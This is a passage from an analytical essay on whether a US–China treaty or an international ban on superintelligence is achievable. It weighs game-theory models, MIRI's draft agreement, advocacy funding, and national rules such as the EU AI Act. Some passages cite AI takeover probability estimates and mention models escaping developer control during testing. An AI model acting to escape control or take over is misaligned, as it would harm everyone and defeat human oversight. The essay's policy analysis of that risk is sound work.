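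Sceptics often cite Ukraine's experience. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its sovereignty and borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine weapons and money, but they did not send troops to fight. A country that held back its AI programme in exchange for a rival's promise would be taking a similar risk. Sceptics also cite North Korea, which joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb anyway.

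Enforcing a ban on dangerous AI could require political resolve as well as weapons and money. As a last resort, it might mean air strikes on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, and the threat would have to remain believable for as long as the ban lasted. Leaders often announce a firm line, retreat from part of it and declare success, and any government thinking of cheating will have noticed this. In *Dystopian International Law*, the legal scholar Marko Milanovic expects the international legal system to be in worse shape in twenty years, but does not think this inevitable.

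All of this shows that enforcement is weak and uneven, but so is the enforcement of much domestic law. Most drivers who speed on a given day get away with it, yet speed limits still slow traffic down. Governments can also keep up costly penalties for decades, as they have with sanctions on Iran. But Iran is much weaker than the countries that punish it, so we can infer little from its case about what anyone could do to the United States or China.

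The Budapest Memorandum is a poor test of enforcement because it set no penalty for invading Ukraine and created no body to impose one. Western governments had to improvise their response, which has nonetheless done Russia considerable harm. The case shows that a promise without enforcement provides little protection, not that treaties never work.

Much of the daily enforcement of an AI treaty would also fall to national authorities. If Washington and Beijing each agreed to limit their own developers, American courts would deal with American companies and Chinese regulators with Chinese ones. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, a post on a forum about doing good effectively, points out that companies do respond to lawsuits and real punishment. Each government would then mainly have to watch whether the other was enforcing the limits.

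If a government itself decides to cheat, the usual penalty is that the other side stops complying. That can be enough to deter cheating without a world police force. Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma once a year, and each would respond to a breach by racing from then on. A state that breaks the agreement gets 5 points in the first year and 1 in every later year, while each state gets 3 a year if both comply. After two years, cheating and complying have both earned 6 points. After three, cheating has earned 7 and complying 9.

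This protection disappears if a cheating state can win outright in the first year, because there are no later years in which to punish it. The lack of an enforcer is therefore a serious objection to AI treaties only to the extent that governments believe in a decisive prize and think they could seize it before anyone responded. Where the gains from cheating are more ordinary, imperfect penalties can still keep most states compliant most of the time.

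### How far the two powers have gone

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, but they did not agree to any limits. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that Trump told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't open up its technology to others. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). If he described both governments' positions accurately, efforts to agree on limits are deadlocked.

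Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks these modest results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve at present. He gave this view at a panel discussion summarised by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. His reason is that the United States has a lead to protect, while China is near enough to believe it can catch up and so has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place. He still sees some value in talks as a way for each government to understand the risks and build confidence in the other.

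The two leaders went slightly further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called on the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions inspections or penalties, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes continuing friction over chips. The meeting suggests that the two countries can agree on slightly stronger shared declarations than the September results indicated, but it provides no evidence that they would accept stronger binding limits.

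### Claims that evidence could settle

Several of the pessimists' main claims are about matters of fact, and evidence could show them to be wrong.

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept terms the other could live with | Either government offers to limit its own developers in exchange for something |
| Inspectors would have to see weights or training secrets | A tested method confirms compliance without exposing them |
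| Powerful states abandon treaties that become costly | Rivals have kept costly arms agreements for long periods |
| Governments' views of AI change faster than they can negotiate | Comparable treaties took months, or survived a change of priorities |
| Governments are far apart on how much AI matters | Their budgets, staffing and diplomacy on AI have converged since early 2025 |
| US–China cooperation is near its ceiling | A later meeting produces a commitment that each side can check |

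Nobody can establish in advance whether the first superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, though governments' plans and spending may show whether they believe it would. "Nearly impossible" is also hard to test, because Leicht gives no probability or date.

Leicht also observes that advocates have made far more progress in designing institutions than in aligning governments' interests. If so, past failures are good evidence that another institutional design would achieve little, but much weaker evidence about what a serious attempt to change governments' minds could do.

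## The case that it is hard but achievable

People who think strong AI governance is achievable mostly agree with Leicht that Washington and Beijing don't want it now, but unlike Leicht, they think that can change. They expect leaders to want limits once convinced that a superintelligence could kill their own citizens, whoever builds it, and they think hardly anyone has tried to convince those leaders yet.

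### Why a partial ban would do little

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky starts by arguing that stopping one person, company or country would barely slow the approach of superintelligence, a point that seems to favour the pessimists. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he runs, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one company, the others would buy the chips it no longer wanted. A country that banned data centres would be no safer from a system built in Iceland.

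Each coal power station that campaigners prevent is a small gain. Yudkowsky thinks AI is different, because closing 5 per cent of AI research would only delay the same outcome a little, rather than save 5 per cent of the lives at stake. Almost all the benefit therefore comes once a ban covers everyone. This makes the problem harder, since one holdout with enough chips could undo everybody else's restraint.

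But if a superintelligence would kill people everywhere, every government has the same reason to want the ban. Yudkowsky points out that the United States and the Soviet Union hated each other but still worked together to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, because neither expected to benefit from a nuclear war.

Fear can change which game two states are playing. In deadlock, for example, both states prefer a joint race to joint restraint. Suppose their leaders come to believe that any race, whether by one state or both, has some chance of ending in a catastrophe worth −20 to each state. Without a catastrophe, the payoffs are the same as before. The table gives the average payoff to state A.

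| | No risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A races alone | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Both race | 3 | 0.7 | −1.6 |
| A restrains alone | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Resulting game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

At a 10 per cent risk, both states do better if both hold back than if both race, so they have something to negotiate about, though each would still gain by cheating. At 20 per cent, neither wants to cheat, and they mainly need reassurance about each other. The value of −20 for extinction is arbitrary, and leaders who thought extinction worse would change their minds at a lower risk.

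Both governments have to be afraid, however. A state that sees a 20 per cent risk and faces a rival that sees none will still race, because racing gives it −1.6 and holding back gives it −4. The nuclear comparison is also weaker here than Yudkowsky suggests, because both superpowers had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, and there has been no similar demonstration of what a superintelligence could do.

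### The draft agreement

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has drafted a treaty of this kind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until it is safe to go on. They think the halt could last decades. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could admit others later.

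The draft's main limit is on training, measured by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a training run uses. The coalition would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. This limit is strict enough that two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, exceeded it by the estimates the draft cites, using about four and five times the maximum. People could keep using existing models.

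A cap on training would not stay effective for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the cap in a little over four years. A single advance can also bring a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is thought to have reduced the computing needed by about as much as two years of typical progress.

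The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or would make the treaty harder to monitor. Narrower work, such as on self-driving cars, could continue. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think it is practical here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Inspectors would watch the chips, and anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. They expect the two countries to bring in nearly all the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or, if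 that fails, by imposing sanctions.

The draft leaves the terms for lifting the limits open to debate but suggests what they might include:

- a field of alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, that has solved problems successfully for years
- a consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
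- a cautious development project under global monitoring

The second condition could be very hard to meet because experts disagree so much about AI now. A government that signed would have to accept that the halt might outlast everyone who negotiated it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would also give up benefits from better AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. It would surrender the American lead too, the concession Leicht thinks Washington has least reason to make. Scher and colleagues still prefer the agreement to a race that they think has at least a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction. A reader who puts that chance at one in ten thousand would probably disagree.

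Governments already restrict nuclear research and inspect sensitive sites. In a talk about the draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher says such precedents show that the treaty's measures are not totally unprecedented, but not that they would be easy to adopt. The draft also proposes starting with confidence-building and transparency, then adding limits as governments become more willing. This staged approach can work only until someone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run. After that, limits on training will no longer be enough, and controls would also have to cover how people use AI.

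### Negotiating before anyone knows the terms

Governments seldom know the terms of a treaty when they start negotiating it. This answers the critics who sometimes object that nobody knows what an AI treaty would say. Countries that want a trade deal begin by agreeing that they want more trade. During the talks, each finds out which industries the other insists on protecting and what it would accept in exchange. Such talks sometimes fail, but not because they began without a finished text. The MIRI draft shows what an AI treaty could say, but it is a weaker answer to the objection because the great powers are unlikely to adopt a text written by a small nonprofit.

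Negotiators need a shared goal, as the recent pandemic agreement shows. In 2021 the members of the World Health Organization agreed that they urgently needed a binding agreement on pandemics, but they disagreed about its purpose. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, and others wanted stronger supply chains, more money for poor countries' health systems, or more attention to animal diseases. The final agreement includes something for most of them but commits them to very little.

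Governments broadly agreed that they had to avoid a nuclear war. They kept that goal after the failure of the first grand plan in 1946, and negotiated a series of partial treaties over the following decades.

This is a good answer to people who want to see the text first. It also weakens the confident claim that China, or the United States, would never agree, since neither has said what it would want in return for accepting limits. But it does not answer the pessimists' main argument, which is that the two governments may not share a goal at all. "No superintelligence until we know it is safe" would be a specific enough goal to build a treaty on. Trump and Xi have endorsed human control of AI only in general terms, which may turn out to be more like the pandemic agreement.

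### What exactly is the difficulty?

Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, suspects that people call coordination infeasible without saying what would stop it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all run companies that build advanced AI, and all have said that it could be a grave danger to humanity. Grace asks whether, if the four decided together that they wanted to pause, they would really be unable to win over the other people they needed or work out how to police the deal. An agreement would also need Xi Jinping, and Grace asks whether the problem is that he won't take their calls, that no incentive could move him, or that they have nothing he wants.

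Some of these questions have fairly good answers. Most company heads have power because boards and investors expect rapid progress from them, and they could lose it if they stopped. Yudkowsky made the same point about Hassabis, though it applies less to four heads acting together. Boards would find it awkward to replace all four just after the four had told the world that their products might kill everyone, and governments would certainly notice. Each head may also trust the others less than himself. If he thinks a rival's AI is much more likely to go wrong, he could conclude that the safest course is to win. And some of them may be less worried than they say.

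These obstacles are serious, but they are the beliefs and incentives of a small number of people, which are much easier to change than "geopolitics" in the abstract. Grace's essay is only a page of questions and doesn't show that the answers are encouraging, but it does put some burden on pessimists to name the obstacle.

Conditional promises could let parties that distrust each other pause without any of them going first. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at recent protests for an AI pause, who proposes a sequence of such promises. Company leaders would agree to pause if the others did, then the United States and China would do the same, and then the rest of the world. In the stag hunt, a conditional promise protects a state from holding back alone, but only if each side can tell quickly whether the other has stopped.

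### Public support and pessimism

Campaigners also hope that voters will push their governments to act. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by the campaign group PauseAI, cites polls in which almost 70 per cent of people support a pause in AI development and over 60 per cent support a treaty banning human-level AI. The group argues that a pause would also be enforceable because few companies make the necessary hardware. By its account, only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only TSMC of Taiwan can manufacture those chips. It also cites treaties on weapons, space and the ozone layer as evidence that governments can restrict a technology.

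The polls are weaker evidence than they look, because people may support a pause when a pollster asks about one and still not care enough to change their vote. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers about AI, AI barely appears in most polls that ask voters what matters most to them, though it is rising fast.

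China is only months behind the United States in AI, so PauseAI has an even weaker case when it suggests that a ban in the United States alone, or even in California alone, would be enough for now because other countries are far behind.

PauseAI's best point is that pessimism about agreement is a self-fulfilling prophecy. This is true in a stag hunt, where doubt about the other side is enough to start a race. An expert who persuades both governments that agreement is hopeless therefore helps to make it so. In a deadlock, optimism would change nothing, because the governments don't want an agreement.

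The group adds that people who think a pause is unlikely should try to get one anyway, unless they doubt the danger or have a better plan. That follows if the stakes are high enough to make up for the poor odds, and if trying does no harm.

### How little anyone has tried

Funding records give mixed support to a common argument from advocates, that nobody really knows how hard governance is because it has had far less money than technical safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which tracks the field's grants and other events since 2005, lists only $0.4 million in governance grants for 2018. In 2017 the largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving, put $43 million into technical safety, though $30 million of it was a single grant to OpenAI. By 2023 governance grants had grown to $18.4 million, not far below the $24.6 million for technical work. The governance figures are probably too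 low, since they don't seem to include a $55 million grant, spread over five years from 2019, to found a policy centre at Georgetown University.

The claim is truer of advocacy (persuading officials and the public) than of governance as a whole. Dickens, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, calls policy advocacy "much more neglected" than technical research. *The current bottleneck* counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. It estimates that roughly 500 people work in AI safety governance overall, and that about a fifth of them try to persuade anyone directly. By comparison, the UN's climate convention has admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers.

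Industry is far better represented than civil society. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023, 84 were with companies and 12 with civil society. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000 in 2025, while 11 large technology companies spent over $105 million lobbying the US government on all issues, not just AI.

Advocates' failure to win a treaty is weak evidence about what a much larger effort could do, and funders could afford one. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving alone gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and would give $1 billion in 2026.

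Miotti, Amadori and Alfour run ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers on the danger of extinction. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, they estimate that $50 million a year would give the group about a 10 per cent chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence within a few years, and that $500 million would give it about a 30 per cent chance. The smaller sum is a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

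Going from $50 million to $500 million takes a little over three doublings, so each doubling would add about six percentage points. That is somewhat below Kwa's baseline of ten, but far from intractable. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, each doubling would add 0.6 points, and people who fear extinction might still think that was worth the money.

The estimate may well be that far off. A reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a forum version of the proposal, complained that the headline relied on probabilities that, according to a footnote, came "mostly by gut feeling". ControlAI's results so far are firmer evidence, but they show progress on something easier than securing a ban. In Canada, a single employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year and helped to bring about several parliamentary hearings. Across all countries, 120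 lawmakers have backed the group's campaign statement, 110 of them in Britain. Politicians risk very little by signing a statement, and those who agree to a briefing are probably more receptive than their colleagues.

With $50 million, ControlAI would concentrate on the G7 countries because it is confident that campaigners can influence them democratically. China is not in the G7, but Miotti and colleagues expect its interests to align with everyone else's once the risk of extinction is clear. They may be right, but the plan depends on that alignment.

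They also expect less resistance than most campaigns face, since almost nobody wants to die. But companies can still oppose a ban by arguing that the danger is remote or that their safeguards work, and they can increase their own spending whenever campaigners do.

### Whether political will can be created

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but believe it would if leaders understood the danger. *The current bottleneck* criticises the field for treating political will as fixed when people can work to change it. The author estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers on AI have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 518 mentioned "cyber", 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover". If officials are unwilling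 to act because nobody has told them about a danger, their unwillingness is weak evidence of what they would do if they knew.

The potential gain from a strong international agreement is large. The essay quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if companies carry on roughly as now, and at about 7 per cent under such an agreement. He has since revised the estimate and expects a smaller reduction.

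Advocates disagree about how easily people change their minds. Miotti and colleagues find that one honest conversation is often enough to win someone's support. *The current bottleneck* says to expect almost nothing from a single meeting. It cites a study of canvassers whose ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations, even though this is among the most effective methods of persuasion measured. On that view, officials have to hear the same message many times from independent people.

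The two accounts may describe different things, since it is easier to tell someone about a danger they had never considered than to change a settled opinion. But according to the essay, some officials who heard the argument dismissed it, so it would not convince everyone who has yet to hear it.

Critics of this optimism reply that what is feasible depends on who holds power now. An agreement needs the consent of particular leaders, who are backed by companies and investors with a great deal to lose. An American president who was privately convinced of the danger would still have to persuade these supporters to give up a lead. If China proposed the idea first, those supporters could call it a trick to slow America down. Trump, who has ruled out slowing down, is due to leave office in January 2029, and Xi has no fixed date for leaving.

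This reply is weak if there are twenty years to act, because leaders, parties and public opinion will all change, but it is strong if there are only two, as many advocates believe there may be. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. On that timetable, advocates would mostly have to persuade governments already in office, and briefing hundreds of legislators may be too slow. *The current bottleneck* suggests focusing on the advisers, senior officials and journalists around a leader, on the theory that a president's views are roughly the average of his advisers' views.

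## The case for partial, national or crisis-driven steps

Leicht expects governments to agree about AI only after something has gone wrong. A disaster or unaffordable costs can sometimes give rival leaders the same interests, which a good briefing rarely does. Leicht's example is the naval arms race that continued for four years after the First World War despite its cost to the victors. It stopped with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, when Britain could no longer afford more warships and the United States had little need for them.

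Several kinds of event might prompt agreements on AI. Terrorists might use AI to develop a pathogen, a rogue state might obtain a dangerous system, racing might become too expensive for the leaders, or economic disruption might set off mass migration. Leicht expects each event to produce its own small agreement, so some dangers would never get one.

### What to prepare before a crisis

Leaders tend to settle such agreements themselves, late at night, with whatever advisers their staff could find, and have no time to design a world organisation. Leicht therefore wants researchers to prepare short proposals in advance, written in the terms that security or labour officials already use and with parts that each work without the others. A proposal on AI and pathogens might have one clause on testing models, another on screening DNA orders and a third on sharing intelligence. Leaders who rejected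 the first two could still adopt the third. Since nobody knows which crisis will come, Leicht would rather have many rough proposals than one polished treaty. Governments that often broker talks, such as Switzerland and Qatar, would also need to understand AI before a crisis.

Haste is dangerous, and Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as an example. Its negotiators sidelined their experts and punished Germany in ways that helped to destabilise Europe. They had about six months, so leaders with only a weekend to reach a deal could do worse.

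The plan also needs a crisis frightening enough to move governments but mild enough to leave them able to act. It will do little to reassure people who expect the first serious loss of control to be irreversible. A crisis could also make governance harder. If the United States blamed China for an AI cyberattack, it might well decide to race harder.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Leicht's preferred model is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It dealt with one danger from one country. Most power reactors and many bombs need enriched uranium, in which engineers have raised the share of the isotope uranium-235. Reactors typically use a few per cent, and a bomb needs about 90. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*, Iran agreed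 to:

- enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years
- keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, also for 15 years
- run only 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for ten years, and dismantle more than 13,000 others
- remove the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons

In return, the UN, the EU and the United States lifted sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could monitor Iran's uranium mines and mills for 25 years and its centrifuge factories for 20, so a secret bomb programme would have needed a secret supply chain as well.

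The penalty, which diplomats called "snapback", was designed so that a veto could not block it. Russia or China could normally have protected Iran by vetoing new sanctions in the UN Security Council. Under the deal, a complaint that Iran had seriously broken its promises led instead to a vote on whether to *continue* lifting the old sanctions, so a single veto would bring them back.

The United States was the first to leave the deal. Donald Trump pulled out in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although the deal had no withdrawal clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025). From July 2019, inspectors found Iran exceeding the deal's limits. When Washington tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions in 2020, the remaining members said it had given up that right. Iran ended the deal's special inspections in February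 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that September.

Before the bombing, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In November 2026 the agency still could not determine what had happened to it, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News).

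Keeping Iran within the deal's limits for about three and a half years from January 2016 was a real achievement, but the deal is an odd model for agreements made quickly in a crisis. The Security Council had been discussing Iran's programme since 2006, and the deal depended on an inspectorate governments had founded in 1957 and a treaty Iran had ratified in 1970. AI has no such inspectorate, so negotiators in an AI crisis would have to create one during the crisis or do without. The example supports building institutions in advance rather more than Leicht allows.

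It also involved six powers restraining a much weaker country. The United States and China could copy it to keep dangerous AI systems away from others, but it is less useful as a model for how they could restrain each other.

### Agencies with a single subject

Governments give up less when an agency can do only one thing. The blog essay *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* attributes the IAEA's reasonable success to its focus on nuclear matters. The essay argues that if campaigners used the agency to promote women's rights in Iran, the agency would lose its standing there and be less able to prevent an Iranian bomb. It also criticizes climate campaigners for tying carbon limits to racial equality, which it says convinced American conservatives that the limits were a pretext.

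On this view, a body meant to prevent dangerous superintelligence should leave copyright, jobs and biased software to others. The technology pact between Britain and the United States ran into trouble when American negotiators brought in food standards, which lends this view some support.

An agency that only forbids things has little to offer the countries it inspects. The IAEA's help with nuclear power and medicine gives countries without nuclear weapons a reason to let inspectors in. An AI agency could similarly offer access to safe models. Its mandate can be narrow in subject and still include both inspection and assistance.

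Narrow rules also go out of date. MIRI's draft treaty limits research as well as computing because a cap on computing alone would stop working within a few years. Governments might readily accept an agency authorized only to count chips, but it could soon be useless. They could reduce this problem by letting the agency revise its thresholds but not take up new subjects.

### Regulators at home

A government needs no foreign consent to regulate its own companies. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, proposes that the United States treat frontier models much as its Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Outside testers would have to examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing for four dangers:

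- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The testers could work for a government agency or for government-licensed private firms. If they found unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release, but only on these four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

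Until then Amodei had mostly supported laws that made companies publish their safety procedures, because rules written before anyone understood the risks could easily target the wrong ones. This had happened with Anthropic's own voluntary policy, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95 per cent of the effort. Amodei changed his position after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how good models had become at finding flaws in software. These rules would apply to both Anthropic and its competitors, but a company that already tests heavily might find them easier to meet.

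The US government's response to the same scare looks a lot like Leicht's reactive governance within a single country. An executive order of 2 June, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were good enough at cyberattacks to qualify. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licences.

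Ten days later, the administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market (Lee, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had vetted, but said such a process should not become the "long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Anthropic's models returned on 1 July.

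These events show that a frightened government can act quickly, but that improvising can leave its rules unclear. Officials reportedly finished the testing framework in early August but did not publish it, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress (2026), calls it "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders do not know for certain which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could hinder testers in Britain and elsewhere.

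The legal basis for requiring licences is also weak. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the president could not require them without an existing law or a new one from Congress. In September the administration turned back towards voluntary promises. Six companies signed a one-page accord that commits them to internal controls and outside audits, which Trump called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board-level review by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

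A bill in Congress from a Democrat and a Republican is firmer. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would make developers submit powerful models to the NSA for 30 days, or 60 if the agency needed longer, and generally carry out its recommendations before release. The reviews would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but apparently not loss of control, the danger behind most calls for a treaty.

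Some US states have passed their own AI safety laws. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

The EU already has a binding law with large penalties. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. These duties began in August 2025. By the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million,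 whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand that a developer withdraw a model from the European market. The Act does not cover systems that governments use only for defence or national security.

Most of these rules apply when a company releases a model. They do much less about a model that escapes its developer's control during testing, or one that the developer keeps private and uses to build its successor.

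### What national rules can do about foreign developers

A government can set conditions for selling in its own market. The EU's rules apply to American and Chinese companies that want European customers, and few large companies would readily give those customers up. But a developer with no interest in the European market can ignore the rules. Governments can also refuse to use foreign models themselves. Another American bill would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices, which would protect the devices but wouldn't slow research in China.

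Controls on chips and chip-making machines go further, because they limit what a foreign company can train. Amodei credits them with much of the American lead and wants democracies to build a coalition around them. Members would share chips with each other, deny them to adversaries and coordinate their safety rules. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally all of them eventually would. The plan would give outsiders a good reason to join, but Beijing could reasonably conclude from it that American talk of safety is about keeping China behind.

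Strict rules at home could also help foreign rivals. RANE warns that American limits on releases might let Chinese companies win the competition to develop and sell models. How much the rules help rivals depends on the length of the delay. A 30-day review uses up about a seventh of a seven-month market lead, and the developer can keep training its next model during the review. A year-long block would let competitors overtake the model before anyone could buy it.

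National regulators can't replace a treaty, but they would help one work. A government can't credibly promise another government that it will stop its own companies if it has no legal power to do so. The United States currently relies on export controls, informal pressure and voluntary promises, so a domestic law on testing could make its signature on a later treaty more credible.

### Agreements with an end date

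Governments might accept limits more readily if they knew when the limits would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty under which China and the members of NATO would cap the computing used to train a model. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for deciding that its purpose had been fulfilled. Their exit terms mostly deal with members that want to leave before that point.

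This matters more for AI, where a cap also holds back medicines and economic growth, than for germ weapons, which hardly anyone expects to become safe. Good criteria for lifting a cap are hard to write, though. Members could wait for a period without AI accidents, but such a period under a cap is weak evidence of what would happen without one, and somebody who wanted to keep the cap could stage an accident. They could defer to a council of experts, but governments may weigh the risks differently and resent the council's power over them.

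Finke would therefore impose the cap first and settle the conditions for raising it later. A new organisation would have five years to propose those conditions. If the members could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke adapts the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study damage to the ozone layer before they accepted any binding cuts. He reverses the order because AI develops so much faster.

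One weakness is that a member could resume racing just by rejecting every proposal until the treaty expired. Developers who expected this could spend the treaty's last year preparing for its end.

A member could also leave early because of extraordinary events, after giving four months' notice. Finke chose this period by imagining a country outside the treaty that starts building a data centre able to match the signatories. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories could leave in time to stay ahead. Without such an outsider, Finke would not include a right to withdraw. The table shows that this notice is fairly short compared with other agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted American and Soviet missile defences.

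| Agreement | Notice required | Members that have left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years, after an initial period | Japan |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | One year, after an initial three | United States, twice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Six months | United States |
| Finke's AI treaty | Four months | – |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | None |

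A right to leave makes a treaty easier to sign but less likely to last. Suppose two states are considering a five-year treaty that is worth 2 to each of them if they continue to support it. Each sees a 30 per cent chance that it will change its mind about AI, in which case being bound by the treaty would be worth −6. Without a right to leave, the treaty's expected value to each state is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6, or −0.4, so neither signs.

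Now suppose either state can leave, and a departure makes each state 1 worse off than if they had never signed. The chance that both stay is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, so the treaty is worth 0.49 × 2 − 0.51 × 1, or about 0.5. Both states now sign, but the treaty is slightly more likely than not to collapse before its term ends.

The notice period helps limit the harm caused when a state leaves. If that harm rose above about 1.9, because the departing state could quickly gain a dangerous lead, signing would again be a mistake. A longer notice period gives the other states more time to catch up, but it also delays a state that has good reason to leave.

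Forbidding withdrawal doesn't guarantee commitment either. A government that dislikes a treaty and can't leave may cheat, and Finke expects more violations where a treaty restricts its members' freedom to decide too much. Governments may also cheat when they are free to leave. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while running a huge secret weapons programme. Open withdrawal at least gives the other members a warning.

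### Whether a weak agreement is worse than none

Critics of an AI pause worry that a weak agreement would stop only the more careful developers. Companies that take the dangers seriously would comply, as would those in countries with independent courts, but an unaccountable government could sign and continue development in secret. Safety researchers might also have to work on old models while the problems they most needed to study appeared in new models elsewhere.

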